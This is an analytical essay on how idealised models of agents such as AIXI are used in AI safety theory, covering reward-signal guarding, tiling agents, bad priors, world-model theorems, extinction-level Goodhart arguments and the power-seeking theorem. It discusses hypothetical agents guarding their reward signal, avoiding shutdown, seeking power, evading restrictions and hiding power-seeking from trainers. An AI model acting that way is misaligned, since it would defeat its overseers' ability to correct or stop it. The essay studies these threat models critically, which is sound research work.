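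Soares and *unbounded analysis* present only informal arguments that AIXI would seize its reward signal or destroy itself by accident. The formula shows that the agent maximises only reward and can't represent damage to its own reasoning, but its behaviour also depends on which programs remain consistent with its experience and which actions it can take. For example, an AIXI that can only output chess moves may have no way to reach its reward signal. Hutter himself describes how AIXI would behave in human society as "essentially unexplored terrain".

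According to Soares, the founders of Google DeepMind listed the completion of Legg's thesis on this theory as one of four signs that the time was right to start work on general AI. This is some evidence that an unbounded solution can encourage practical work, although Legg was one of the founders and was unlikely to be neutral about his own thesis.

### Assuming away the hard part

A theorist can make a problem easy by removing the part that nobody understands. In the standard example, the tiling agents problem, the theorist tries to describe an agent that would approve of building a successor with the same goals, which would in turn approve of a similar successor, and so on. *Unbounded analysis* compares this to working out how to fire a cannonball around a perfectly round Earth with no atmosphere. A person who can't explain how that would work doesn't understand orbits, even though nobody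 plans to do it.

An agent with unlimited computing power could simulate its successor exactly and approve it if the results are good, but only if the successor is smaller than the agent. If each agent needs twice the memory of its successor, an agent with 1,024 gigabytes can have a successor with 512, and the tenth successor will have only one. People are interested in this problem because they expect machines to build successors at least as capable as themselves. Exact simulation doesn't solve that problem, because an agent can't predict everything a more capable successor will do.

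The paper was too easy to write, which is a warning sign that its solution left something out. The remedy is to state exactly what is missing and add it to the problem as a requirement. Here, the first agent must be able to approve its successor without knowing exactly what the successor will do.

Theorists then tried agents that reason by formal proof in a world with known rules. Suppose each agent acts only after proving that the action is safe. To approve a successor that follows the same rule, the first agent has to conclude that whatever the successor proves to be safe really is safe. If both use the same formal system, the first agent must trust that system in general. Löb's theorem rules this out, because a system of this kind can prove "if this system proves S, then S is true" only when it can already prove S. The first agent can trust a successor that uses a weaker system, but then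 each generation has to be weaker than the one before, as with the simulation.

This version is still very unrealistic, but it contains a difficulty that more computing power does not remove. The difficulty may come from the use of formal proof, and agents that reason with probabilities may not have it. Even so, the model has been useful because it gives anyone who thinks probabilities solve the problem a specific case in which to show how.

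### Hiding the problem in a symbol

A theorist can also name the difficult part of a problem without solving it. Suppose she wants to repair AIXI so that it avoids falling anvils. She writes that her agent maximises its expected reward plus R, where R is the expected utility of everything that might alter its reasoning or destroy its hardware. The formula now includes the effect of anvils, but she hasn't said how to calculate R, which the article calls a residual term. If she tries to write the program, she can fill in the part for ordinary rewards but has nothing to put for R. Such a paper is also easy to write, and it doesn't improve its readers' understanding of the problem.

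Sometimes a theory consists entirely of an undefined symbol. The article imagines a philosopher who says that an ideal chess program should choose the move with the greatest ideal goodness, and who represents goodness with a Greek letter. A programmer could write the code that draws the board and accepts the opponent's moves, using random numbers as placeholders for goodness. When she tried to replace them, she would discover that she had no idea how to calculate goodness. Shannon also used a symbol, f(P), for the value of a position, but the full game tree determines that value.

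A specification passes the test if a competent programmer could write out its steps for an imaginary computer of any size. Taken strictly, AIXI fails, because its weights require a hypercomputer. Still, every term in Hutter's formula has an exact meaning, so people can prove theorems about it and calculate its choices in small cases such as the two buttons. The philosopher's theory fails because its terms are not defined exactly enough for even a hypercomputer to calculate anything. A theorist who uses an incomputable symbol should therefore be able to define its correct values, even if no machine could find them.

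### Code that nobody can run

Many computer scientists distrust unbounded analysis because they have seen researchers present an impractical algorithm as a nearly complete solution that only needs more computation. They also object, more generally, that researchers can't find their mistakes by testing a program that nobody can run. Computer science teachers tell students to write working code partly because doing so reveals which of their ideas only sounded precise.

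Defenders of the method reply that people often discover this kind of mistake before they run anything. The programmer with the chess theory got stuck when she couldn't write the part that calculates goodness. She could have discovered the problem sooner if, instead of drawing the chessboard, she had tried to write the steps on a whiteboard. Realistic detail can also hide the main idea. Shannon's outline would do more to convince Poe that machines can play chess than the code of Deep Blue would.

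The reply works for missing definitions, but not for mistakes about how a complete program will behave, which a theorist working only on paper may never discover. The genetic algorithm that made a radio out of a circuit board had a clear specification, yet its designers learned what it would do only by running it. Shannon, too, gave only rough numbers in his scoring formula and said they should be settled by experiment.

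Defenders also say that existing programs are often too limited to show the behaviour in question. Researchers worked on tiling agents almost entirely on paper for about nine years, because AI programs of the time could not reason naturally about changing their own code. *unbounded analysis* describes such reasoning as far beyond current algorithms, but a reader later pointed out in a note on the article that "current" meant a decade ago and that nobody can now make the claim with confidence. This reason for not running programs is therefore weaker than it was, and a theorist who still relies on it should say which part of her problem today's programs cannot represent.

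## Checking whether the result survives more realistic assumptions

A theorist who can't run her ideal agent can still test her result on paper. She lists the model's false assumptions, marks the ones the result depends on, and replaces those one at a time with more realistic ones to see how much of the result remains. Philosophers call this de-idealisation.

### Weakening one assumption at a time

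The hundred-day agent guards its signal when p × (N − 1) is greater than 1. Suppose instead that the guard works only with probability g, and uses up c units of reward rather than one. Guarding is then worth N − c − p(1 − g)(N − 1), while not guarding is still worth 1 + (1 − p)(N − 1), so the agent guards when g × p × (N − 1) is greater than c. With a hundred days and a 5 per cent chance of disconnection, it guards when 4.95 × g is greater than c.

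| Assumption | More realistic version | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|
| It earns one unit a day | It earns some other fixed amount a day, and guarding costs one day's earnings | Guards as before |
| The guard always works | The guard works with probability g | Guards if g is above about 20 per cent |
| Guarding costs one unit | Guarding costs c units | Guards if c is below 4.95 |
| The agent knows that the chance of disconnection is 5 per cent | The agent has only an estimate | Guards if the estimate is above about 1 per cent |
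| The agent knows that somebody could disconnect the signal | The agent has no idea of this | Never guards |

The result disappears if the agent doesn't know it can be disconnected, so a theorist who applies the model to a machine should first check whether the machine knows this.

Changing one assumption at a time can miss changes that reverse the result only when combined. If the guard works half the time and still takes one unit, the agent guards, because 2.475 is greater than 1. If the guard always works but takes three units, the agent still guards, because 4.95 is greater than 3. But if the guard works half the time and takes three units, the agent doesn't guard, because 2.475 is less than 3.

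Rice (2019), in *Models Don’t Decompose That Way*, raises a more general objection to the procedure. Many accounts of modelling assume that we can separate a model's accurate parts from its inaccurate ones, and then excuse the inaccurate parts because they distort only what is irrelevant. Rice argues that this requires assumptions that models do not usually satisfy. The parts of the hundred-day agent can be separated, because its whole behaviour follows from one short inequality. The parts of AIXI are harder to separate, because a theorist who limits its computing power must also change the list of environments it considers and the way it weighs them.

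### Two reasons for using a false assumption

Michael Weisberg's *Three Kinds of Idealization* (2007) sorts idealisations by their purpose. In Galilean idealisation, scientists simplify a problem because the full version is too hard to calculate. According to *Idealized Models, Holistic Distortions, and Universality*, the philosopher Ernan McMullin defended this practice on the condition that scientists can, at least in principle, replace the simplifications as their science progresses. In minimalist idealisation, scientists keep only the factors that make a difference to what they want to explain, and they don't plan to put the rest back. In the third kind, they use several incompatible models of the same thing for different purposes. Elliott-Graves and Weisberg's *Idealization* (2014) adds that each kind has its own justification. Walmsley, in *Everything Wrong with Multi-Model Idealization*,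 thinks that the minimalist kind is too minimal, and that the third misdescribes ensemble modelling, in which scientists run many models of one system side by side.

The two main kinds of idealisation have to pass different tests. If a theorist made an assumption for convenience, removing it should change the result somewhat and make it more accurate. If she made it to isolate what matters, removing it should hardly change the result, and a large change means that she isolated the wrong thing.

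In chess, the assumption of unlimited computing power was a convenience, and programmers later replaced it with search to a limited depth. A theorist may instead ignore computing limits because she believes that any capable agent would guard its reward, whatever its limits. She hasn't supported that claim until she adds some limits to the model and gets the same result.

### Putting the details back

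Knuuttila and Morgan (2019), in *Deidealization*, argue that de-idealising a model is rarely as easy as reversing its idealisations, because models are much less flexible than that suggests. They divide the work into recomposing, reformulating, concretising and situating, and they regard it as a creative part of modelling.

All four come up when somebody tries to make an ideal agent realistic:

- Recomposing changes the parts of the model and how they fit together. An agent with limited memory needs a rule about what to forget, and the ideal agent has no such rule to restore.
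- Reformulating changes the mathematics. A sum over every possible program has to become something a computer can finish, such as a sample of programs.
- Concretising makes an abstract concept specific. "Reward" has to become a particular number that particular equipment records.
- Situating fits the model to a case. A model of agents in general has to become a model of, say, a robot in one company's warehouse.

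A theorist has choices at each of these points, and different choices can give different results. For example, there are many rules for forgetting, and an agent that forgets rare events first may forget that anyone ever disconnected a signal. So the theorist has to specify the more realistic agent and derive the result again, rather than just say that it would behave "roughly like" the ideal one.

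### Approaching a limit and being at the limit

Theorists sometimes justify an infinite agent as the limit of better and better finite ones. Norton (2012), in *Approximation and Idealization*, explains why this justification can fail. He uses "approximation" for an inexact description of a real system and "idealisation" for a different system, real or fictional, that has some of the properties we want to describe.

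A ball falling through thin air shows the difference between an approximation and a new system. Its speed after t seconds is gt − gkt²/2 + …, where g is the acceleration due to gravity and k measures air resistance. When k is small and the fall is short, gt is a good approximation. It is also the exact speed of another ball falling in a vacuum. Moving from the approximation to the new system is harmless here, but it may not be with infinite limits.

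Norton compares three shapes that grow for ever, and asks each time what happens to the ratio of surface area to volume.

| Shape | Ratio that the growing shapes approach | What the shape becomes | Ratio of that object |
|---|---|---|---|
| A capsule of radius 1 whose straight middle part gets longer | 2 | An infinite cylinder | 2 |
| A sphere whose radius r gets larger | 0, since the ratio is 3/r | Nothing | None |
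| A sphere of radius 1 stretched in one direction into an ellipsoid | 3π/4, about 2.36 | An infinite cylinder | 2 |

As the capsule gets longer, it approaches an infinite cylinder, which is a good stand-in for a very long capsule. The growing sphere has no limit, because every point of an infinite sphere would have to be infinitely far from its centre, and space has no such points. We can still say that the ratio for finite spheres approaches 0 as they grow.

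Near its middle, the ellipsoid looks more like a cylinder as it gets longer. But halfway from the middle to the tip, its radius is always √(1 − 1/4), or about 0.87, so the tapering parts never become a smaller share of the whole. If the half-length is a, the surface area approaches π²a and the volume is 4πa/3, so the ratio of surface area to volume approaches 3π/4. Using the infinite cylinder to estimate this ratio for a very long ellipsoid would give an answer about 15 per cent too low, and making the ellipsoid longer would not remove the error.

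Infinite systems can also behave in ways that no finite system does. Norton describes an infinite chain of masses joined by springs. The equations allow it to be still and then start moving without any cause, which a finite chain can't do. He concludes that physicists should go by the finite systems, and change or drop the infinite one if it behaves differently.

Robert Batterman and some other philosophers disagree. They argue that physicists need infinite systems to explain changes such as boiling, because the abrupt jumps appear in the mathematics only when there are infinitely many particles. Norton replies that the standard calculations take the limits of properties of finite systems, and that a perfectly abrupt jump in a real kettle would refute the atomic theory. Norton's advice suits an engineer whoever is right about boiling, because she is interested in finite machines.

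### Intelligence that grows without bound

A claim that begins "as intelligence grows without bound" does not specify what is growing. It could be memory, speed, the number of steps planned ahead, or the share of choices the agent gets right. One of these can grow without the others, and each gives a different series of agents. A theorist should name the quantity, state the result for every large finite value, and only then ask whether there is an agent at the limit.

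We can do this with the number of days in our small model. With a 5 per cent chance of disconnection, the agent guards whenever it has at least 22 days to run, however long that is, and the advantage of guarding keeps growing with more days. But an agent that runs for ever expects an infinite total reward whether it guards or not, so comparing the totals gives it no reason to guard. The infinite agent therefore doesn't show us how very long-lived agents behave.

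The example of a bottle of wine that improves every day shows the same point more sharply. An agent with n days to live waits until the last day and drinks wine of quality n, so it does better the longer it lives. But an immortal agent that always waits when tomorrow's wine will be better never drinks.

Even if a program that copies AIXI's method gets closer to AIXI as its computing power grows, real machines may not do the same. A neural network with more computing power may get better at its tasks without copying that method, so its improvement alone is not evidence that it is approaching AIXI.

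### AIXI and the choice of universal machine

AIXI starts by giving some weight to every computable environment. These weights, called a universal prior, depend on the choice of universal machine. In pure prediction the choice matters little. If a program can produce the sequence being predicted, the number of errors Solomonoff's method makes is at most a fixed multiple of the length of the shortest such program, and switching machines changes that length by at most a constant. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that there can be no such theorem for AIXI.

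Leike and Hutter's main construction is the dogmatic prior. Suppose that rewards lie between 0 and 1, and that an agent can expect an average of 0.2 by doing nothing and might earn as much as 1 by acting. The construction uses a universal machine that has a short program for a nasty environment. This environment looks exactly like the ordinary ones as long as the agent does nothing, but once the agent acts, its reward is 0 for ever. Setting an adjustable number ε to 0.1 gives the nasty environment a weight of 1/1.1, or about 0.91, and leaves about 0.09 for the ordinary ones. Acting is then worth at most about 0.09 × 1 = 0.09, which is less than the 0.2 expected from doing nothing, so AIXI does nothing.

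AIXI also never gets evidence that it is wrong. While it does nothing, the nasty environment and the ordinary ones produce the same observations, so the weights never change. AIXI is still following its definition perfectly, and a different choice of machine can make it follow any other computable policy just as persistently. For instance, when it has to predict random-looking bits, a suitable machine can make it get only one bit in three right, when guessing would get half.

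For an AIXI with a fixed lifetime, Leike and Hutter also construct an indifference prior, which in effect scrambles the agent's actions with a random string before they reach the environment. Every scrambling has the same weight, so all actions are equally good and every policy counts as optimal. The machine that defines this prior is very artificial, because its shortest program has to be longer than the agent's lifetime.

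The dogmatic machine is harder to dismiss as unnatural. With ε = 0.1, it can run any program written for the ordinary machine with only four extra bits. Theorists could require a machine that is simple to describe using some standard machine, but then they would have to choose the standard machine. In 2010 Markus Müller tried to define a natural machine by how easily different machines simulate one another, but his method turned out to have no solution.

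These results undermined most of the senses in which theorists had called AIXI optimal. Hutter had proved that AIXI is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in one. Leike and Hutter proved that this is true of every policy, because for any policy there is some computable environment that rewards exactly its choices and punishes others. AIXI also has the highest possible score on Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence, but only if the measure uses the same machine as AIXI. With a different machine, AIXI can score arbitrarily close to the minimum, and a policy of doing nothing can score arbitrarily close to the maximum.

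Leike and Hutter concluded that AIXI is "a relative theory", dependent on the choice of machine. They were looking for unlucky or hostile choices, so their result doesn't show that a sensible choice would produce a foolish agent. Some older results also survive. AIXI still learns to predict the rewards of the policy it actually follows, and an AIXI that looks only one step ahead still predicts sequences well, because threats about the distant future don't affect it. But a theorist who says that AIXI is optimal now has to specify which machine's weights she is using and explain why those weights are relevant to the world she cares about.

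### What later versions restored

Assuming a more realistic limit on computing power doesn't remove this dependence on the prior, and it adds a new way for the agent to fail. AIXItl, a computable version of AIXI that limits the length and running time of programs, looks for proofs of how well those programs would do. Jan Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), includes a Gödel prior that prevents AIXItl from taking any action.

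Tor Lattimore's BayesExp, an agent that sometimes acts just to learn, is weakly asymptotically optimal in every computable environment, meaning that its average shortfall from the best achievable reward shrinks to zero over time, whichever machine is used to set the weights. But the best achievable reward is judged from wherever the agent has ended up, so an agent can meet this standard by walking into a trap where all rewards are tiny and then doing as well as possible there. As Leike and Hutter point out, BayesExp also has to try actions that it believes are very likely to be extremely damaging or dangerous.

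*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), which develops an embedded successor to AIXI, likewise notes that a bad prior can stop AIXI from converging to the best actions, and that Thompson sampling reduces the problem. An agent using Thompson sampling draws one environment at random, with probability proportional to its weight, and acts for a while as if that environment were real. The idle agent above would draw one of the ordinary environments about 9 per cent of the time, and would have a 61 per cent chance of doing so at least once in ten draws. It would then probably act and discover that nothing terrible happens, but if the nasty environment were the real one, the same draw would ruin it.

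An embedded agent predicts its own actions as part of the world, which addresses the fixed boundary between AIXI and its environment. The prior is a separate idealisation, and fixing one does not fix the other. With a bad prior, an agent that can represent an anvil falling on its own hardware may still have absurd beliefs about what the anvil would do.

### Proving a result for every agent that performs well enough

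Another approach is to assume only that an agent performs well, without assuming how it reasons, and to prove something about every such agent. Theorists call such results selection theorems, and *What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026) is a recent contribution. The best-developed examples concern world models, which are roughly an agent's information about what its actions lead to. They bear on an old dispute, in which the roboticist Rodney Brooks argued that the world is its own best model and that intelligent behaviour doesn't need an internal representation of it.

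An earlier attempt, Roger Conant and Ross Ashby's good regulator theorem of 1970, is much weaker than the claim often attributed to it, that anything that controls a system must contain a model of it. Their "model" can be a rule that gives the same response to every state of the system, and such a rule contains no information about the system.

Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, consider an agent that must cope with changes in its surroundings. Suppose it is deciding whether to take an umbrella, which is worthwhile when the chance of rain is above 50 per cent. We don't know the natural chance of rain, but we can ask the agent what it would do if somebody made it rain with probability q and otherwise left the weather alone. If it starts taking the umbrella at q = 0.375, the total chance of rain at that point, 0.375 + (0.625 × the natural chance), must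 equal 0.5, so the natural chance is 20 per cent. Richens and Everitt use many such questions to reconstruct which things in the environment cause which, and how strongly.

The agent's regret is how much worse it does than the best possible policy. If the regret is zero, the reconstruction is exact for almost all decision problems. The exceptions are finely balanced cases, such as when a variable affects how much the outcome varies but not its average. If the regret is small but not zero, the errors grow in proportion to it, and the reconstruction may leave out weak causal links.

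The assumptions are demanding. Without retraining, the agent must do well under a large class of changes to every variable in the environment, and under all mixtures of those changes, though it is told which change has occurred. The changes must also affect what it ought to do. Finally, its decision must not affect the environment, so the result applies to diagnosing a patient but not to treating one. This last condition excludes most of what people mean by an agent, though Richens and Everitt expect that others can remove it.

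Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, do cover agents that act on their environment. They assume that:

- the environment has finitely many states, at least two actions, and rules that don't change;
- the agent can see the whole state, and can get from any state to any other;
- the agent responds to a goal by choosing actions without randomness;
- for every goal with up to n steps, it succeeds with at least 1 − δ times the probability that the best possible agent would have.

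A robot that pushes a sticky door illustrates how the proof works. We give it a choice of two goals: press a red button and then have the door open at most 30 times in the next 100 pushes, or press a blue button and then have it open more than 30 times. Its first press shows which outcome it treats as more likely. We repeat the choice with other numbers in place of 30. If the robot switches from blue to red at about 30, the door opens on about 30 per cent of pushes. We can learn this without looking inside the robot or waiting for it to push the door.

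If P is the true probability of some result of an action, the estimate is wrong by at most √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

| True probability P | Steps in the goals, n | Failure rate, δ | Largest possible error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10 | 10% | 25 percentage points |
| 50% | 100 | 10% | 7.5 percentage points |
| 50% | 1,000 | 90% | 7.1 percentage points |
| 1% | 100 | 10% | 1.5 percentage points |

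In the third row, an agent that does only a tenth as well as the best one must still encode accurate information if its goals are long enough. But in the last row, the error of 1.5 points is larger than the probability itself, so a capable agent may not encode the fact that an unlikely event can happen. An agent with only one-step goals needs no world model. If its goal is to have the door open at the next step, it will push whether pushing works 30 per cent of the time or 60, so its choice doesn't reveal the probability.

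Richens and colleagues also tested the method on trained agents in an artificial environment with 20 states and 5 actions. These agents violated the fourth assumption, because each failed completely at some goals. The average error still fell at about the predicted rate as the agents learned to achieve longer goals. The test is a useful check that the result doesn't depend on perfect reliability, although the environment was tiny.

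Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, weakened the assumptions further by extending the theorem to agents that choose at random and to environments that they can only partly see, and by reducing the number of goals they must be able to achieve. For agents that choose at random in a fully visible environment, the error bound is looser and the failure rate has to be below one half. This limit is needed because an agent that tosses a coin to pick between the red and blue buttons, and then does as well as it can, gets at least half the best possible chance of success, even though its choices reveal nothing about the door. So the result for an agent that fails 90 per cent of the time depended on the assumption that it never chooses at random.

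The 2025 theorem also assumes that the agent can always get back to any state. Permanently disconnecting the reward signal violates this assumption, as does destroying the agent's hardware. The theorem therefore doesn't establish that a capable machine would know how likely somebody is to disconnect its signal, and the hundred-day model depends on the machine knowing this.

A critic can accept these theorems but object that "world model" means very little in them. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) observes that people use the term for predictors, video generators and simulators, and that even a policy can count as implicitly containing a model. Richens and colleagues say they prove only that the information is present in the agent's policy. They don't claim that the agent uses it to plan, or knows it in any deeper sense. Someone who wants to predict a machine's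 plans also needs to show that the machine uses the information to make them.

This approach assumes ideal performance instead of ideal reasoning. No existing machine is known to succeed at every long goal in a realistic environment, so the agents in these theorems may not exist either. The advantage is that people can test performance from outside, which they can't do with an assumption about unlimited thought.

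### When several models agree

If we can't remove a false assumption, we can check whether models with different false assumptions give the same result. This is called robustness analysis. In 1966 the biologist Richard Levins summed it up as "our truth is the intersection of independent lies".

A well-known robust result of Volterra's model of predators and prey is that a poison that kills both can increase the average number of prey. In his equations, the average number of prey is m/b and the average number of predators is r/a, where m is the predators' death rate, r is the prey's growth rate, and a and b describe how predators catch prey and benefit from it. If m = 0.4, b = 0.004, r = 0.5 and a = 0.01, there are on average 100 prey and 50 predators. A poison that kills both at a rate of 0.1 raises m to 0.5 and lowers r to 0.4, which changes the averages to 125 prey and 40 predators. Weisberg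 and Reisman found the same effect in their model of individual animals, which makes quite different simplifications, so there is reason to think that the effect doesn't come from Volterra's equations alone.

Steven Orzack and Elliott Sober objected that models may agree because of something they have in common and not because of anything in the world. Suppose, for example, that each false assumption has a 30 per cent chance of producing the result by itself. If three models rest on three unrelated false assumptions, the chance that false assumptions produce the result in all three is 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or 2.7 per cent. If they all rest on the same one, the chance is still 30 per cent, and adding a fourth such model won't lower it.

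The world-model theorems agree whether the surroundings or the goals change, and whether or not the agent chooses at random, so those details probably don't produce the result. But the theorems all assume good performance over a very wide range of tasks, and their proofs all work out probabilities from the point where an agent switches between two options. Their agreement is therefore no evidence about machines that do well only on the tasks their makers tested.

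Most models of ideal agents also assume that the agent is a maximiser. Adding more models of this kind would not show whether an agent that chooses differently would guard its reward signal. A better test is an agent that accepts the first plan it thinks of that it expects to earn at least 90 units. Guarding the signal earns 99 units and not guarding it earns an expected 95.05, so the agent takes whichever option it thinks of first. If its minimum is 97 instead, it guards the signal. Whether it does so therefore depends on the minimum it sets, a factor that someone studying only maximisers would have no reason to consider.

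## Checking the step from a theorem to a claim about real AI

A result can hold under every realistic assumption that a theorist tries and still not support the claim that people draw from it. The model may leave out something that the argument for the claim depends on, or a word may mean different things in the theorem and the claim. For example, "power" may mean having many options in a proof, and having control over people in the sentence that cites the proof. To judge whether a theorem supports a claim about real AI, readers should therefore check what the model contains, and then what the theorem's terms mean.

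### A rocket aimed at the Moon

*Extinction Risks from AI* (Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson, 2024) uses a story about a rocket to explain how to check what a model contains. Alice has built a rocket and is sure that it will land on the Moon. Bob thinks it will miss, because it is pointing straight at the Moon and the Moon will move away before the rocket gets there. They agree to settle the matter with a model. An accurate one might need differential calculus, which neither of them understands and which may not have been invented in their world. But they can evaluate Bob's argument with an inaccurate model, as long as it includes the directions of the rocket and the Moon, the Moon's movement, and the time the rocket takes to reach the Moon's old position.

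A model can include all this and still mislead people. Suppose the Moon moves 1,000 kilometres while the rocket is on its way. In a model that treats the Moon as a point, the rocket misses. But the real Moon has a radius of about 1,700 kilometres, so a rocket aimed at where its centre was at launch will still hit it. Kovarik and colleagues therefore claim only that their conditions are necessary. The conditions help people reject unsuitable models quickly and notice what a promising one lacks.

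### An argument about extreme goals

Kovarik and colleagues apply the same method to an argument about AI. Goodhart's law is the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. What they call the weak version of "Extinction-level Goodhart's Law" is the hypothesis that virtually any goal, pursued to the extreme, would cause human extinction. It is weak because it leaves open whether anything could ever pursue a goal that far. The argument they analyse has four steps:

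1. People's attempts to specify their values will be imperfect, because ideas such as "happiness" and "being alive" are hard to express in terms of fundamental physics.
2. A badly specified goal gives an agent reasons to disrupt its surroundings, because it can take almost anything apart for resources.
3. Disruption taken to the extreme would kill everyone, because people depend on their bodies and their environment.
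4. Restrictions on a sufficiently powerful agent will fail, because the world offers many ways round them.

To illustrate the last step, they imagine a robot whose owner draws a chalk circle round it and orders it to stay inside. The robot could persuade a person to act for it, build a second robot that the order doesn't cover, rub out the chalk, or find a trick its owner never thought of.

Each step gives a condition that a model must meet, and these are numbered NC1 to NC4. A model fails NC1, for example, if its agent has only two actions, labelled "help" and "harm", because the labels hide the difficulty of specifying what harm is. The boat-racing game Coast Runners fails NC3 because nothing in it represents the death of everyone, although somebody might take a crash to mean that the boat's captain has died. To meet NC4, a model needs at least one of four features that correspond to the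 robot's ways out: other agents that respond flexibly, a way for the agent to copy itself, restrictions that exist inside the environment, or workings that the designer doesn't know about.

Two more conditions apply whatever the argument is. The first, NC0, requires that somebody designed or chose the model mainly because it represents the subject reasonably well. The rules of chess meet NC0 as a model of the game people play, but not as a model of a war between two medieval kingdoms. The second, FS ("formally solvable"), requires that an outstanding team of experts could find near-optimal strategies for the goals in question and prove them near-optimal. Some variants of poker meet FS, but the real world does not. A model that fails only FS may still be useful for experiments.

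The table applies all six conditions to two environments. One is a small decision problem in which an agent chooses once among three end states, including shutdown, and then stays in that state forever. The other, which Kovarik and colleagues invented, is richer. It models the whole Earth inside a shooter game such as Doom, where every living person controls a character and can talk to nearby players.

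| Condition | Three end states | The Earth in a shooter game |
|---|---|---|
| NC0: somebody designed or chose it mainly as a reasonably accurate model | Not met; its attraction is that it is easy to solve | Not met; it is a contrived example |
| NC1: things people care about are not basic elements of the model | Not met; an end state could stand for harm only by having that label | Met; the players want to have fun, which nobody can define formally |
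| NC2: the agent can change or dismantle virtually anything | Not met; it can only choose | Not met; most of the game world is inert |
| NC3: some outcomes stand for human extinction | Not met | Met |
| NC4: the agent has some way round restrictions | Not met | Met; it can talk players into acting for it |
| FS: experts could find near-optimal strategies and prove that they are | Met; the agent picks the state with the highest reward | Not met |

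### Informative models and solvable models

Kovarik and colleagues suspect that this is a general pattern. Each of their conditions makes a model more complicated, so a model that meets NC0 to NC4 may be too complex to solve. Researchers could run experiments instead, but the relevant ones might require building more and more powerful AI, which is what worries them. Human extinction caused by AI might then be "invisible to existing scientific methods".

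They take no side on whether the risk is real, and their conditions apply equally to people on both sides. A sceptic's proof that an agent in a tiny model leaves everybody unharmed does no more to settle the argument than a proof of the opposite. They also do not prove that an informative model must be unsolvable. They suggest splitting the question into parts that simpler models could handle. One model might show whether badly specified goals lead to disruption, and another whether restrictions hold. This seems the most promising approach, but somebody would have to combine the answers, and a restriction that holds against the agent in one model might fail against the agent in the other.

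The conditions are also specific to one argument, so a model that fails them may still be adequate for another. Suppose someone argues that a company's program will guard its reward signal because training has made it want reward, it knows that somebody may disconnect the signal, and it can stop them. A model for evaluating this argument can leave out human extinction, but it needs a training process that could produce a program with either this goal or a different one. The hundred-day agent has no such process.

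### Shutdown and random rewards

The three end states are enough to answer the narrower question of how often an agent would avoid shutdown if we knew nothing about its goal. One way to represent our ignorance is to draw each state's reward independently, with every value from 0 to 1 equally likely. The agent chooses the state with the highest reward. Each state is equally likely to have it, so avoiding shutdown is optimal with probability 2/3. With 99 other end states instead of two, the probability would be 99/100.

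This is weaker evidence that capable machines will avoid shutdown than it may seem, because the result depends on how the rewards are drawn. Suppose we draw the reward for shutdown from 0 to 2 and leave the other two as they were. Half the time it will be above 1 and beat both of the others. The other half of the time it is equivalent to a draw from 0 to 1, and is the highest one time in three. Shutdown is therefore optimal with probability 1/2 + (1/2 × 1/3) = 2/3, and the chance that the agent avoids it falls to 1/3. Even with 99 other end states, the agent avoids shutdown slightly less than half the time.

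The agent and its options are the same in both cases, and only our assumption about which rewards are likely differs. We can't use either figure to predict what a real machine will do until somebody explains why its goal resembles a reward drawn under one assumption or the other.

### What "most" means in the power-seeking theorem

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, avoid choosing a single distribution of rewards. They work with Markov decision processes, which consist of states, actions that move an agent from state to state with certain probabilities, and a reward for each state. A policy specifies the agent's action in every state. An optimal policy achieves the highest possible expected reward over time, usually with later rewards counting for less.

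The orbit of a reward assignment is the set of all assignments produced by shuffling its rewards among the states. In the theorem, "most" reward functions favour one option over another if, in every orbit, at least as many members favour the first option as favour the second. For example, suppose the rewards in our small problem are 1, 2 and 3. There are six ways to assign them, and shutdown gets the 3 in only two of these. The agent therefore avoids shutdown in the other four.

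The same method works when the rewards are uncertain. Suppose we draw one state's reward from between 0 and 2 and the others from between 0 and 1. The orbit then has three members, one for each state that could get the wider range.

| State whose reward ranges from 0 to 2 | Chance that shutdown is optimal | Chance that the agent avoids shutdown |
|---|---|---|
| Shutdown | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| The first alternative | 1/6 | 5/6 |
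| The second alternative | 1/6 | 5/6 |

Avoiding shutdown is the more likely outcome in two of the three rows, so the theorem holds even though the probability in the first row is only 1/3. But the theorem does not establish which row describes a given machine. An engineer who has designed her machine to accept shutdown may have good reason to think that the first row describes it. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that some members of an orbit may be more likely than others in practice, and that designers usually try to specify a good reward function. They add that it may be hard to find a reward function that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking.

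Their general results cover much larger environments, though only under certain conditions. One result holds however much the agent discounts later rewards, but it requires the futures open after one action to include a relabelled copy of the futures open after another. Few environments have such exact symmetry. Another result applies to agents that care only about their long-run average reward. If there are at least three states where such an agent could stay for ever, it tends not to end up in any particular one of them. In the video game Pac-Man, a player caught by a ghost has only the "game over" screen left, while a player who escapes can still reach thousands of end points. Most reward functions therefore favour escaping, including many that are unrelated to the game's usual score.

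This second result is about where an agent ends up, so it doesn't rule out passing through a state on the way, as when a robot rests in the middle of a room and then moves on. Shutdown is different in the model, because the agent can never leave it. If engineers can restart the real machine and expect to do so, treating shutdown as an end state may be a mistake.

Turner and colleagues define the power of a state as how well an agent can do from there, averaged over possible reward functions. They leave out the reward for the agent's current state and scale the total so that it stays finite when the agent cares about the distant future. In our problem, with all rewards between 0 and 1, an agent at the start can get the best of three draws, which averages 3/4, while an agent in the shutdown state gets a single draw, which averages 1/2.

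Under this definition, optimal agents do not always tend to seek power. Turner and colleagues describe an environment in which one move leads to a state with power 3/4 and another to a state with power 2/3. The first move is optimal with probability only 1/3, because for most goals it is a detour. The probability that a move is optimal depends on how often it beats the alternatives, regardless of the margin, whereas power depends on how much an agent can gain on average.

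### From optimal policies to trained systems

People often cite the theorem when they discuss systems that companies might train. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022), for example, presents it as a formal statement of instrumental convergence, Nick Bostrom's thesis that some intermediate goals are useful for almost any final goal. The paper summarises the theorem carefully, saying that for random reward functions, optimal policies tend to move to high-power states in many environments. But it gives a separate argument for worrying about training. Power-seeking often produces results that trainers reward, so trainers who punish it when they notice it may end up rewarding machines that do it discreetly. The theorem does not model training, so it does not support that argument, which needs evidence about training.

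Turner and colleagues caution that learned policies are rarely optimal and that most real tasks give an agent only a partial view of its surroundings. They expect their main conclusions to generalise, but say they haven't proved that superintelligent agents will seek power.

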